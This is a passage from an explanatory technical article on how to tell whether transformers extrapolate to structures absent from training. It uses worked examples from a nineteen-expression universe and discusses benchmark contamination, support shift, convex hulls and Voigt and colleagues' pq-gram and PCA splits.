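# Whether transformers can extrapolate to structures absent from their training data, and how to build the splits that test it

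## What can it mean for a structure to be absent from the training data?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Developers train it on examples such as prose, program code or formulas, and it then generates new sequences. It extrapolates when it produces correct answers of a kind that the training examples did not include. Researchers disagree about how well transformers do this, partly because they mean different things by "absent from the training data". A formula may be missing by chance although the data contain similar ones, or the data may contain nothing like it. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence about the other.

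### Training, generation and scoring

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or part of a word; in a formula it can be a single symbol. Formulas need no brackets if each operator is written before its arguments, so x × sin x becomes the four tokens "× x sin x". At every position the network uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from the tokens so far, then outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

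During training, the penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Gradient descent then shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and the cycle repeats. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives pseudocode for this loop.

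A network that generates formulas usually also receives the data that the formula should fit. In *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, Sato and Sato (2026) study networks that take a set of numerical points and output an expression that generates them. The penalty during training is based on the tokens of one reference expression, so if the reference is x × sin x and the network favours sin x × x, the penalty is high even though the two are the same function.

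A trained network outputs only probabilities, so a separate rule has to turn them into a sequence. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, which can miss the most likely sequence. For example, a network might give + a probability of 0.6 as the first token and × a probability of 0.4. The token sin then has probability 0.5 after "+ x" and 0.9 after "× x", and every other token in these two sequences has probability 1. Greedy decoding starts with + and produces x + sin x, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but x × sin x has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search finds x × sin x by keeping several partial sequences at each step and dropping the rest, and keeping two is enough here. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* describe greedy decoding as a local best choice and beam search as an approximation to the global one.

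Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different answers. A temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. Low values concentrate the probability on the leading candidates, and high values spread it out. In an example from *Transformer Explainer* (2024), an interactive teaching tool, the top word has a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a higher one. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p. Without such a cutoff, every token has a nonzero probability, so a transformer can in principle produce any sequence. In practice, it matters whether a correct sequence appears within a reasonable number of tries.

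Researchers measure that with pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who introduced it along with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. For each problem they draw n samples, count the number c that pass all the tests, and compute

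pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all selections of size k that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible selections and 56 of them miss, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.67 for the same counts, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The reported score is the average over all problems. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

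They grade by running the code, because comparing its text with a reference solution would reject the many other programs that do the same job. This is a sensible way to grade usefulness, but it complicates the study of novelty, as a small example shows.

### A universe of nineteen expressions

In this literature, a universe is the full, enumerated set of structures from which training and test items are drawn. One example is the set of all expressions in x that use +, × and sin, with at most two operators. Each expression is a tree with operators at its internal nodes and x at its leaves, and in an ordered tree left and right count as different. This universe has nineteen ordered trees: one with no operator, three with one and fifteen with two. They represent only thirteen distinct functions, because swapping the two sides of a sum or product can produce a different tree for the same function.

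| Operators | Functions with a single tree | Functions with two mirror-image trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | none |
| 1 | sin x, 2x, x² | none |
| 2 | sin(sin x), sin 2x, sin x² | 3x, x + x², x + sin x, 2x², x³, x sin x |

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) uses a universe of the same type, but with about seven million programs. These programs combine four arithmetic operations and five functions in trees of up to six operators. This universe also contains many equivalent programs, which are written differently but give the same output on every tested input.

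If we remove one tree, x + (x × x), and train on the other eighteen, the removed tree is a missing instance. The training set still contains its mirror image, (x × x) + x, and many other trees with the same parts.

A combination is missing when its parts appear in the training data but never together. To leave out the combination of sin and ×, we remove the three trees that contain both: sin(x × x), x × sin x and sin x × x. Of the sixteen trees that remain for training, five contain sin and seven contain ×.

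Removing all the trees with two operators makes that size absent from the training data. This leaves four trees to train on and fifteen to test on, and none of the four computes any of the nine functions in the table's bottom row.

Defining a missing region requires a measurement. Suppose we place each expression on a line according to its value at x = 3 and remove everything above 10. This removes the six trees for x + x² (value 12), 2x² (18) and x³ (27). The highest values left in training are 3x and x², both at 9. Absence is now a matter of degree, since x + x² lies 3 units from its nearest training item and x³ lies 18. Researchers normally describe each structure with a vector of many numbers, which can capture either how the expression is written or how it behaves. The cut at 10 also leaves no tree that mixes + with ×, so a failure on x + x² might come from the distance or from the missing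 combination.

A random split, the usual way to divide data, creates missing instances and hardly any other kind of absence. Suppose four of the nineteen trees are held out at random. If one of the four has a mirror image, the chance that the mirror image stayed in training is 15 in 18. The chance of holding out all three trees with both sin and × is 16 in 3,876, or about 1 in 242. Four held-out trees cannot include all fifteen larger trees or all six high-valued ones. The problem is worse in larger universes. When a researcher holds out a random fifth of seven million programs, a pattern that occurs in a thousand of them will still occur in about 800 training programs. A random split does not change the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of structures it can produce. A model can therefore score high on such a split and still fail completely on a missing combination, size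 or region.

### New reference answers and new outputs

All four cuts describe the reference answer rather than what the model writes. Target novelty means that the reference answer lies outside the training region, and output novelty means that the model's own answer does. Whenever the grader accepts equivalent programs, a correctly solved problem can have one kind of novelty without the other.

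In the earlier example of a missing instance, the training set lacks the reference x + (x × x) but contains (x × x) + x. A model that copies the second expression from the training set passes every test and earns full credit under pass@k, even though it has produced nothing new. Voigt and colleagues point out that their own scoring credits any program that behaves like the reference, even if its sequence of operations differs.

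Whether a model can solve a held-out problem with a kind of expression it saw in training depends on which structures the split holds out and which operators are available. In the nineteen-expression universe, sin x² and x sin x both require combining sin and ×, so if the split holds out that combination, a correct output must be new. Holding out a size is equally strict. But if subtraction is added, (x + x) − x is a two-operator tree that computes x, so a model trained only on shorter expressions could solve that problem by outputting x.

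Sato and Sato measured the novelty of the targets separately from the novelty of the model's outputs. They trained NeSymReS, a transformer that writes formulas, on 100,000 expressions and tested it on 150 whose structure, ignoring constants, did not occur in the training set. Over 97% of the expression trees that the model wrote were nevertheless copies from the training data. Sato and Sato had chosen operators for which different structures always represented different functions, so a copied structure could approximate the target curve but could not be equivalent to the target formula. If they had reported only how closely the outputs fitted the points, a reasonable fit could have been mistaken for evidence that the model had produced a new structure.

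To show extrapolation, a model must give an answer that is both correct and outside the training region. Novelty alone is not enough, because a model sampled at a high temperature produces many unfamiliar expressions, most of them wrong. Checking whether an answer is outside the training region requires the training data.

### Why public benchmarks leave the question open

Outsiders do not have the training data for most commercial models. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 models and found that developers had made the overlap between training and test data public for only 9, four through openly licensed training data and five through published statistics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and judged that none adequately disclosed this overlap. Downloadable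 models don't help much, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release theirs and still scored poorly on transparency overall.

When people have been able to check training data for test material, they have often found it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's check of a benchmark of 500 tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem text. This shows that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but not how much of their scores depended on it. OpenAI also found signs that exposure raised the odds of success, and it stopped reporting the benchmark. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after estimating, in *Separating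 signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken, some because their tests reject correct solutions. A failure on a public benchmark can therefore be as hard to interpret as a success.

Verbatim copies of test items are easier to filter out of training data than semantic duplicates, which pose the same task in other words, pose a more general version of it, or supply the idea that solves it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates in the open training corpus of the language model Olmo 3. They covered all the data from the later training stages and 1% of the much larger initial corpus. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. No standard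 filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. A language model labelled the duplicates, and in a hand-checked sample it missed real ones more often than it flagged false ones, so the true figures are probably higher.

In their next experiment, they split MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems, randomly in half and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the added training data, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, did not change. This is limited evidence against transfer between benchmarks, because the model already scored near chance on TrueDetective, and duplicates of MBPP did raise results on HumanEval, from 55% to 67%. Still, a twenty-point gain on "unseen" items is what one would expect if the held-out half consisted of missing instances from a region that training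 now covered. With duplicates at the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real corpora, 4 per 10,000 training examples for each test item, three models still gained 10 to 11 points on the held-out half, though for Olmo 3 part of that difference came from a decline in the uncontaminated comparison model.

Other evidence suggests that training data does not usually contain wholesale copies of tests. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a scan of samples from four training corpora for text shared with twelve benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, under 0.3% of the items matched. Dropping the overlapping items barely changed the model comparison for which the scan was done. Wholesale copying does happen, however, and Spiesberger and colleagues also found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic logic-puzzle test set, word for word, in one of Olmo 3's training sets,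 an error that its developers have since corrected. The low and high figures differ mostly because they count different things. For example, a search for shared strings would treat x + (x × x) and (x × x) + x as unrelated.

Some benchmarks avoid copies by using only problems published after a model's training data ends. But a competition problem published last week may still restate one from ten years ago. Voigt and colleagues point out that without the training data, nobody can calculate how far a new problem is from the nearest old one. They and others therefore train small transformers from scratch on universes they have listed in full, where they can look up whether a given structure was in the training set.

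## When does a test set lie outside the region a model was trained on?

Even with a list of every expression in the universe, researchers may disagree about whether a given expression lies outside the region the training set came from, because they may describe the expressions differently or define "outside" differently.

### Density shift and support shift

In a finite universe, the support of a distribution P consists of every structure s with a non-zero probability:

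supp(P) = {s : P(s) > 0}.

Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. In a density shift, P and Q have the same support but different probabilities. In a support shift, Q gives some probability to structures outside the support of P, and in a support-disjoint split the two supports do not overlap. For continuous quantities, where a single point usually has probability zero, *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines test data as out of support if some region has positive probability under Q and zero probability under P.

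A density shift can raise a model's expected error only by a bounded factor. If no structure is more than κ times as probable under Q as under P, the expected error under Q is at most κ times the expected error under P. Suppose P gives each of the nineteen expressions from the earlier example a probability of 1/19, and Q splits half its probability equally among the three trees that contain both sin and ×. Each of these trees has probability 1/6 under Q, so κ is 19/6, or about 3.2, and a model that errs 2% of the time under P errs at most about 6.3% of the time under Q. If the three trees have zero probability under P, no such κ exists, and a model that makes no errors under P can still fail on all three.

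A test set can lie partly inside the training domain and partly outside it. *Positional Attention* (2024) describes tests on lists of numbers from a wider range than the training lists. With two numbers per list and twice the training range, up to 44% of the test lists could still fall inside the training domain. With eight numbers and ten times the range, at most 0.34% could.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of a shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two distributions. Its "diversity shift" is half the total difference in probability over those features, so it is 0 when the supports match and 1 when they are disjoint. Estimating it from real images requires choosing a threshold below which a probability counts as zero. Any claim about support based on a finite sample involves a similar choice.

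### Disjoint samples and disjoint regions

The earlier random split has fifteen trees for training and four for testing, with no tree in both lists. If we treat each list as a distribution, their supports are therefore disjoint. The same is true of every split without repeats, however easy the test is.

In a very large input space, training and test sets will almost never overlap, even if both come from the same distribution. Baxter (2019), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, distinguishes this from giving the two sets disjoint supports, so that no input could ever appear in both. A theorem by David Wolpert implies that no learning algorithm beats guessing on unseen inputs if every possible target function is equally likely, and Baxter argues that the theorem matters only when the supports are disjoint. That claim is too strong, because under the theorem's assumption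 the expected error on unseen items is 1/2 for any training sample that leaves something out, as *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) explains. A shared support helps only if the seen items carry information about the unseen ones.

Voigt and colleagues use the same distinction in their experiments on seven million programs. In their density experiment, both distributions formally cover the whole universe of programs, but the training and test lists share none. Their interpolation test also uses programs absent from training. In their extrapolation test, a boundary rather than chance keeps the test programs out of training.

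Calling a split "disjoint" is therefore informative only once researchers have grouped the structures, either by a feature or into cells of a chosen size. In the earlier example of a missing instance, x + (x × x) counts as absent from the training data if every tree is its own group, but as present if it shares a group with its mirror image. Coarser groups make a disjoint split a stronger test, but they can become too coarse to allow one. If the only feature is "contains x", no disjoint split exists, because every tree contains x.

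### A sine curve in two coordinate systems

Changing how the inputs are represented can turn a test set that lies entirely outside the training region into one that covers exactly the same region. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, not a transformer, to predict sin x from x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. The average absolute error, divided by the average absolute value of the target, was 0.3% on the training interval and 155.9% on the test interval. When they gave an identical network the pair (sin x, cos x), which takes the same values on both intervals, instead of x, the error was 0.3% on both.

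In the coordinate x, the two intervals meet only at π, so the test set lies outside the training support. However, the pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle of radius one, and adding 2π to x gives the same point. For example, x = 1 and x = 1 + 2π both become (0.84, 0.54). Each interval covers the whole circle, so the supports are equal in these coordinates.

This is an easy case, because the target is itself one of the two coordinates. It also depends on an assumption that the training interval can hardly confirm. The polynomial

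x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

differs from sin x by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at x = 1 + 2π it reaches about 57. If the polynomial were the true target, the circle would put two inputs with different correct answers at the same point. Scored against the polynomial, the network with circle coordinates had an error of 99.8% beyond the training interval. A new description makes a test item familiar in a useful sense only if the items that it merges have the same correct answer.

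Changing coordinates can make extrapolation easier without bringing the test set inside the training region. Aguilar and colleagues also trained models on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested them for x between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms turns these intervals into 0 to 0.69 and 0.69 to 2.30, which still meet only at an endpoint. When both input and output are logarithms, the curve becomes a straight line. Linear regression extrapolated with an error of 3.2% because it correctly assumed a straight line, while a neural network given the same coordinates had an error of 83.3%.

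Programs have no natural coordinate like x. Voigt and colleagues use one embedding for how a program is written and another for how it behaves, so a program can be inside the training region in one embedding and outside it in the other.

### Convex hulls and nearest neighbours

A different criterion uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with no negative weights. On a line, this is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the new point lies in the hull and extrapolation if it does not. They argue that in high dimensions a new point almost never lies in the hull. They cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball, which shows that when d is large, a new point is likely to lie in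 the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. In 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They used a pretrained network to represent each image as 512 numbers. When they kept ten of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% to 95% of the test images in three standard datasets fell inside the hull of the training images, but with thirty numbers, only 0% to 14% did. Since networks classify these test images well, they conclude that whether an image lies inside the hull is a poor indicator of performance.

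The hull criterion is even less useful for Boolean inputs, which are strings of 0s and 1s. A weighted average of several strings has a 0 or a 1 at a given position only if all of those strings agree there, so every string lies outside the hull of the others. Points on a sphere have the same property. Voigt and colleagues scale the vectors that describe how programs are written to length one, so they all lie on a sphere. Under the hull criterion, even their interpolation test is extrapolation, except for programs whose vectors match a training program's. In the sine experiment, a new point on the circle also lies outside the hull of any finite training sample, yet the network's error was only 0.3%.

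Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the number of dimensions is misleadingly high. The paper examines image classifiers with 128 neurons in their last hidden layer and uses a second network to compress the activities of those neurons. Eight numbers, or sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this argument and pointed out that even a one-dimensional curve can have a high-dimensional hull if it bends through many dimensions. Both observations are correct, because a new angle on the circle can lie between two known angles along the curve and still fall outside their hull in the plane.

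Bonnasse-Gahot got a more useful result by compressing the activities to sixteen numbers, which left about half the test images inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted the classifier's correctness much better than hull membership did. The classifier made more errors on images that were inside the hull but far from any training image, and it was usually right about images just outside the hull. This pattern did not hold for a weak classifier on one dataset under some distance measures.

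Researchers who predict environmental conditions at unsampled locations face the same problem. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) argues that a large gap inside the hull should count as a new area. It compares the distance from each prediction site to its nearest training site with the distances among the training sites. The comparison matters because a distance of 0.1 is large if training items are typically 0.001 apart and small if they are 1 apart.

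Distance has weaknesses too, because it depends on the embedding and has no natural cutoff. It works best as a supplement to support, with a boundary defining the held-out region and distance measuring how far into it a test item lies. The convex hull adds little to either criterion.

### Seen parts in unseen combinations

A structure can lie outside the support even when training covers each of its parts, a case Netanyahu and colleagues call out-of-combination. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of training images with two balls that are never both high. The Cartesian product of the seen positions, which pairs every position of one ball with every position of the other, includes the missing image with both balls high. If one of the balls had never been high, the product would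 not include that image. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) treats this second case as ordinary interpolation if the missing values lie in the middle of a part's range, and as ordinary extrapolation if they lie at its end.

Training data that contains every part does not by itself determine the correct output for a new combination of parts. Suppose a function of two parts gives f(a₁, b₁) = 2, f(a₂, b₁) = 5 and f(a₁, b₂) = 7. If f adds a separate contribution from each part, then f(a₂, b₂) = 5 + 7 − 2 = 10, but if f multiplies the contributions, the answer is 5 × 7 / 2 = 17.5. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) treats the general problem as filling in the missing entries of a table, which is possible only if the table has a simple enough structure.

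Wiedemer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits the training data will also be right on new combinations of parts. The main conditions are that the model combines parts by the same rule as the process that generated the data, and that training reveals enough about each part. In their experiment, an ordinary network learned to draw images of two shapes. The training images showed many variants of each shape, but always paired with one fixed form of the other. The network reproduced these images almost perfectly but failed on new pairings.

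Combinations can also be new to different degrees. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) point out that even when the training and test supports are disjoint, the number of features a test item shares with its closest training item can vary. A small blue cube might share two of its three features with that item, or only one, and earlier studies gave both kinds of test the same name. Across more than 5,000 training runs on image data, accuracy usually rose with the number of shared features. No model generalised properly to feature values that were absent from training.

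### Turning an unseen input into an unseen combination

Netanyahu and colleagues propose turning other out-of-support problems into problems of this kind, where the test input is a new combination of parts seen in training. They replace an input x with the pair (x − x′, x′), where x′ is a training input that they call the anchor. Suppose training covers −π to π and the test input is 4. With 3 as the anchor, 4 becomes the pair (1, 3). Training includes the input 3, and it includes inputs that differ by 1, such as 0 and 1. But it cannot include the pair (1, 3), because that pair represents 4, which is outside the training range.

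Rewriting alone gains nothing, and Netanyahu and colleagues acknowledge that the new problem may be just as hard as the old one. They therefore assume that the answer is a sum of a few products, each of a function of the difference and a function of the anchor. The sine curve fits this form with two products:

sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ.

A model restricted to two products could therefore learn the four functions from training pairs and compute sin 4 correctly without being told that the curve repeats. The restriction matters because, with ten products, the polynomial from the earlier example also fits the form.

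Their theorem bounds the expected squared error on the test by the expected squared error in training times

κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴),

provided that the training error is small enough. Here κ reflects how well the training pairs cover the parts of the test pairs, M is the largest possible size of an answer, and σ² is larger when the seen parts are more varied. With κ = 2, M = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the factor is 1,028, so the guarantee is useful only when the training error is very small.

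Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, extend the idea from inputs to whole functions. They treat sin(x²) as a known function, x², followed by a known step, "apply sin". *Known Unknowns* (2025) applies the method to outputs outside the training range, in this case the properties of materials rather than their descriptions, and warns that the guarantees may not fully carry over from inputs. They may not fully carry over to program writing either, because the held-out structures there are also outputs.

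### Three hard cases from the nineteen expressions

The definitions disagree even in a universe of nineteen expressions. Each row of the table describes a different split.

| Held out of training | Test item | Set of operators | Number of operators | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with both sin and × | x × sin x | unseen | seen | 0.42; inside the hull, 0.28 from the nearest training value |
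| Trees with values between 10 and 20 at x = 3 | (x + x) × x | unseen | seen | 18; inside the hull, 9 from the nearest training value |
| Trees with two operators | x + (x + x) | seen | unseen | 9; at the edge of the hull, equal to a training value |

No training tree combines multiplication and sine, the two operators in x × sin x. A researcher who checked only values would miss this, because the expression's value is close to that of sin x and well inside the range of the training values.

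The value of (x + x) × x is 18, which lies between the training values 9 and 27, so it is inside the hull. Now suppose training omits only the two trees for x³. The highest remaining value is 18, so x³, at 27, is outside the hull, though it is also 9 away from its nearest training value. Yet (x + x) × x is arguably more novel than x³, because the split that removed it also removed every other tree that mixes + with ×.

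The third case, x + (x + x), computes 3x, which has the same value at x = 3 as the training expression x × x. Comparing values at more points would separate these two, but a description can still merge items that need different answers, as with the polynomial on the circle. Voigt and colleagues want their behavioural embedding to capture the shape of a curve, so they subtract the mean of a program's outputs and divide by the standard deviation. This gives x, 2x and 3x identical vectors, although the grader accepts only a program with exactly the right outputs.

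By size, 3x is clearly outside the training region, which contains only x, sin x, x + x and x × x. It could also count as an unseen combination of seen parts, with x + x as the anchor and "add x" as the step, because adding x turns x into x + x. But "double it" also turns x into x + x, and it turns x + x into 4x. The four training trees do not determine which step a model learns.

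## How is a space of structures cut into a training region and a held-out region?

Seven million programs are too many to sort by hand, so researchers need a rule that assigns each one to the training region or the held-out region. Voigt and colleagues turn every program into a vector and hold out the programs whose vectors are farthest from the center. Other researchers hold out clusters, cells of a grid, combinations of parts, whole problems or sizes. These rules differ in what they guarantee about the test items.

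### Enumerating programs and grouping equivalent ones

Voigt and colleagues build programs from one input, x, and the operators +, −, ×, /, sin, cos, exp, log and √. The grammar has no numbers, but programs can produce some, such as 0 from x − x and 1 from exp(x − x). The number of possible trees grows quickly with size, from 9 with one operator to 117 with two and about 12 million with six.

After enumerating the programs, Voigt and colleagues run each one on 10,000 random inputs between −10 and 10. They reject a program if more than 95% of its outputs are infinite or undefined, as happens with log(x − x). They also require 1,000 valid input-output pairs, because the model later receives those pairs as its description of the task.

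They then group equivalent programs by comparing outputs on the 10,000 inputs. Their supplement gives √(x × x) and x as an equivalent pair, but the two differ for negative x, so this test would separate them. The main experiment keeps every program in a group as long as its tree is unique, which gives the universe of about seven million programs. A supplementary experiment keeps only the shortest program in each group and trains on 100,000 programs instead of a million.

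If the universe includes several programs that compute the same function, a split based on syntax can put some of them in the training region and others in the held-out region. A model can then solve a held-out task with a program from the training region, which is the kind of correct but unoriginal answer discussed earlier. Keeping only one program per function prevents this.

### Describing programs by their syntax

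To compare how programs are written, Voigt and colleagues break each tree into small overlapping pieces called pq-grams. Augsten, Böhlen and Gamper invented pq-grams in *Approximate Matching of Hierarchical Data Using pq-Grams* (2005) to match records such as street addresses across databases. A pq-gram consists of one node, called the anchor, its p − 1 nearest ancestors, and q of its consecutive children. Empty nodes, written ∅ below, fill the gaps, with p − 1 above the root, q − 1 at each end of every row of children, and q under each leaf.

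With p = q = 2, the tree for x × sin x has seven pq-grams. Each lists the parent, the anchor and two children.

| Anchor | Parent | Row of children | pq-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| × | ∅ | ∅, x, sin, ∅ | (∅, ×, ∅, x), (∅, ×, x, sin), (∅, ×, sin, ∅) |
| x, on the left | × | ∅, ∅ | (×, x, ∅, ∅) |
| sin | × | ∅, x, ∅ | (×, sin, ∅, x), (×, sin, x, ∅) |
| x, under sin | sin | ∅, ∅ | (sin, x, ∅, ∅) |

Augsten and colleagues prove that a tree with l leaves and i other nodes has 2l + qi − 1 pq-grams, which is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 here. They define the distance between two trees as 1 − 2s/t, where s is the number of pq-grams the trees share and t is the total number in both. The mirror image, sin x × x, shares the four pq-grams in the lower three rows of the table, so its distance from x × sin x is 1 − 8/14, or 0.43. The expression x + sin x shares only (sin, x, ∅, ∅) with x × sin x, so its distance is 0.86.

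Counting edits would reverse that order. Changing × to + takes one edit, while swapping the two sides takes two, because sin has to be deleted from one place and inserted in another. The pq-gram distance gives more weight to changes in nodes that have children, and those changes affect more of the tree. Voigt and colleagues do not report their values of p and q, so nobody can recompute their distances from the paper alone.

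The main advantage of pq-grams is speed. *Similarity Search* (Augsten, 2021) compares every tree in one set of about 300 address trees with every tree in a second set of similar size, which took 8.1 seconds with pq-grams and 14 minutes with the ordinary edit distance. *The pq-Gram Distance between Ordered Labeled Trees* (Augsten, Böhlen and Gamper, 2010) also proves that the pq-gram distance is a lower bound on a version of the edit distance that gives more weight to changes to nodes with many children. According to Augsten's slides, however, this result requires p = 1, and pq-grams with that setting do not record a node's parent.

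Some programs that compute different functions have identical pq-grams. For example, exp x − exp(sin x) and exp(sin x) − exp x are negatives of each other, but both branches under the minus sign start with exp, so swapping them leaves every pq-gram unchanged for any p and q. Any embedding made from pq-grams therefore gives the two programs the same vector and puts them on the same side of the boundary.

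Voigt and colleagues turn the pq-grams into vectors in three steps:

1. Feature hashing assigns each pq-gram to a position in a long vector, and the program's vector counts how many of its pq-grams fall at each position. Different pq-grams occasionally share a position.
2. A truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) replaces the long vector with 32 numbers. It picks the 32 directions that reproduce the whole table of counts with the smallest squared error, so patterns that are rare across the universe have little influence.
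3. Dividing each vector by its length makes all lengths equal to one. The result reflects the mix of patterns in a program more than their number.

### Describing programs by their behaviour

For the behavioural embedding, Voigt and colleagues evaluate each program at N evenly spaced inputs and standardise the outputs. The squared distance between two standardised curves is 2N(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. The curves for exp x − exp(sin x) and its negative have a correlation of −1, so they are as far apart as two curves can be, although their syntactic vectors are identical.

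Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the N numbers to 32 by subtracting the average curve and keeping only the directions in which the curves vary most. Unlike the syntactic vectors, the resulting vectors are not rescaled afterward.

### Choosing the centre and the radius

Voigt and colleagues make a separate split for each embedding. They take the median vector μ as the centre and choose the radius r so that 80% of the programs lie within r of μ. The model trains on a million programs from inside this radius. The interpolation test uses 1,000 other programs from inside the radius, and the extrapolation test uses 1,000 from outside it.

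The rule leaves no margin at the boundary, so a program just outside may be almost identical to one just inside. Voigt and colleagues therefore measured the nearest-neighbour distance of every test program. The distances were close to zero in the interpolation test and clearly larger in the extrapolation test. In the syntactic split, pass@1 fell from 18.8% inside the boundary to 13.0% outside it, while in the behavioural split it was 13.1% on both sides.

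Two facts about these regions follow from the definitions, although Voigt and colleagues do not derive them.

### Derivation: on unit-length vectors, the ball is a spherical cap

Every syntactic vector v has length one, so its squared distance from the centre is

‖v − μ‖² = 1 + ‖μ‖² − 2 v·μ.

A program therefore lies within the radius exactly when

v·μ ≥ (1 + ‖μ‖² − r²) / 2.

For example, if the median has length 0.5 and the radius is 1, the condition is v·μ ≥ 0.125. The cosine of the angle between v and μ must then be at least 0.25, so the angle can be at most about 76 degrees. If the sphere is a globe with its north pole in the direction of μ, the training region is everything north of a certain latitude and the held-out region is everything south of it. Both regions are caps.

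The syntactic boundary depends on a single number, v·μ, so programs with the same value fall on the same side even if their 32-dimensional embeddings differ in other ways. The held-out programs have an unusual mix of patterns, but the split does not guarantee that any particular pq-gram, operator or combination is missing from training. A researcher who wants to know whether sin ever appears directly under × in the training programs has to check them.

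### Derivation: functions that PCA captures badly tend to land near the centre

After standardisation, the squares of a program's N outputs add up to N, so every curve has length √N. (Constant functions are an exception, because their standard deviation is zero.) PCA splits each curve into a part that it keeps and a part that it drops. If we ignore the average curve that PCA subtracts first, Pythagoras' theorem gives

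N = (length kept)² + (length dropped)².

Suppose N is 1,000. If PCA keeps 95% of a curve's squared length, the shortened vector has length √950, or about 31. If it keeps only 10%, the length is √100, or 10. PCA centres the data, so the median vector is probably near the origin, in which case the badly captured curve tends to be closer to the median.

The 32 directions mostly capture shapes that many programs share. They are likely to miss a rapid oscillation or an isolated spike that few other programs have in the same place. Some of the strangest functions in the universe may therefore end up in the training region, while the held-out region contains shapes that differ from the typical one but are still captured well. This makes the equal scores on the two sides of the behavioural boundary weaker evidence of extrapolation to strange behaviour than they seem. A researcher could check this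 by recording how much of each curve PCA keeps and comparing the two regions.

### Sampling more evenly within the same support

In their density experiment, Voigt and colleagues use the embeddings differently. They change how often programs occur without drawing a boundary. For the "diverse" data they sample evenly over groups of equivalent programs, so a function with a hundred written forms counts no more than a function with one. For the "syntactic" and "semantic" data they want even coverage of an embedding, and they use inverse-density sampling:

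probability of drawing program p ∝ d₅(p),

where d₅(p) is the average distance from p to its five nearest neighbours. Programs in sparse areas thus get larger weights.

This weighting makes coverage exactly even only in one dimension. Suppose neighbouring points are 1 apart in one area and 2 apart in another. On a line, the first area is twice as dense, and the double weight on points in the second makes up for it. On a plane, the first area is four times as dense, but points in the second still get only double weight. With 32 numbers per program, the rule gives sparse areas more weight but doesn't fully correct for crowding.

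Equivalent programs create another problem. They have identical behavioural vectors, so if at least six programs in the universe compute the same function, each has at least five neighbours at distance zero. Taken literally, the formula gives these programs zero probability of being sampled. Unless the code adds a small constant, the semantic sample therefore leaves out every function with six or more programs.

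### Holding out whole clusters

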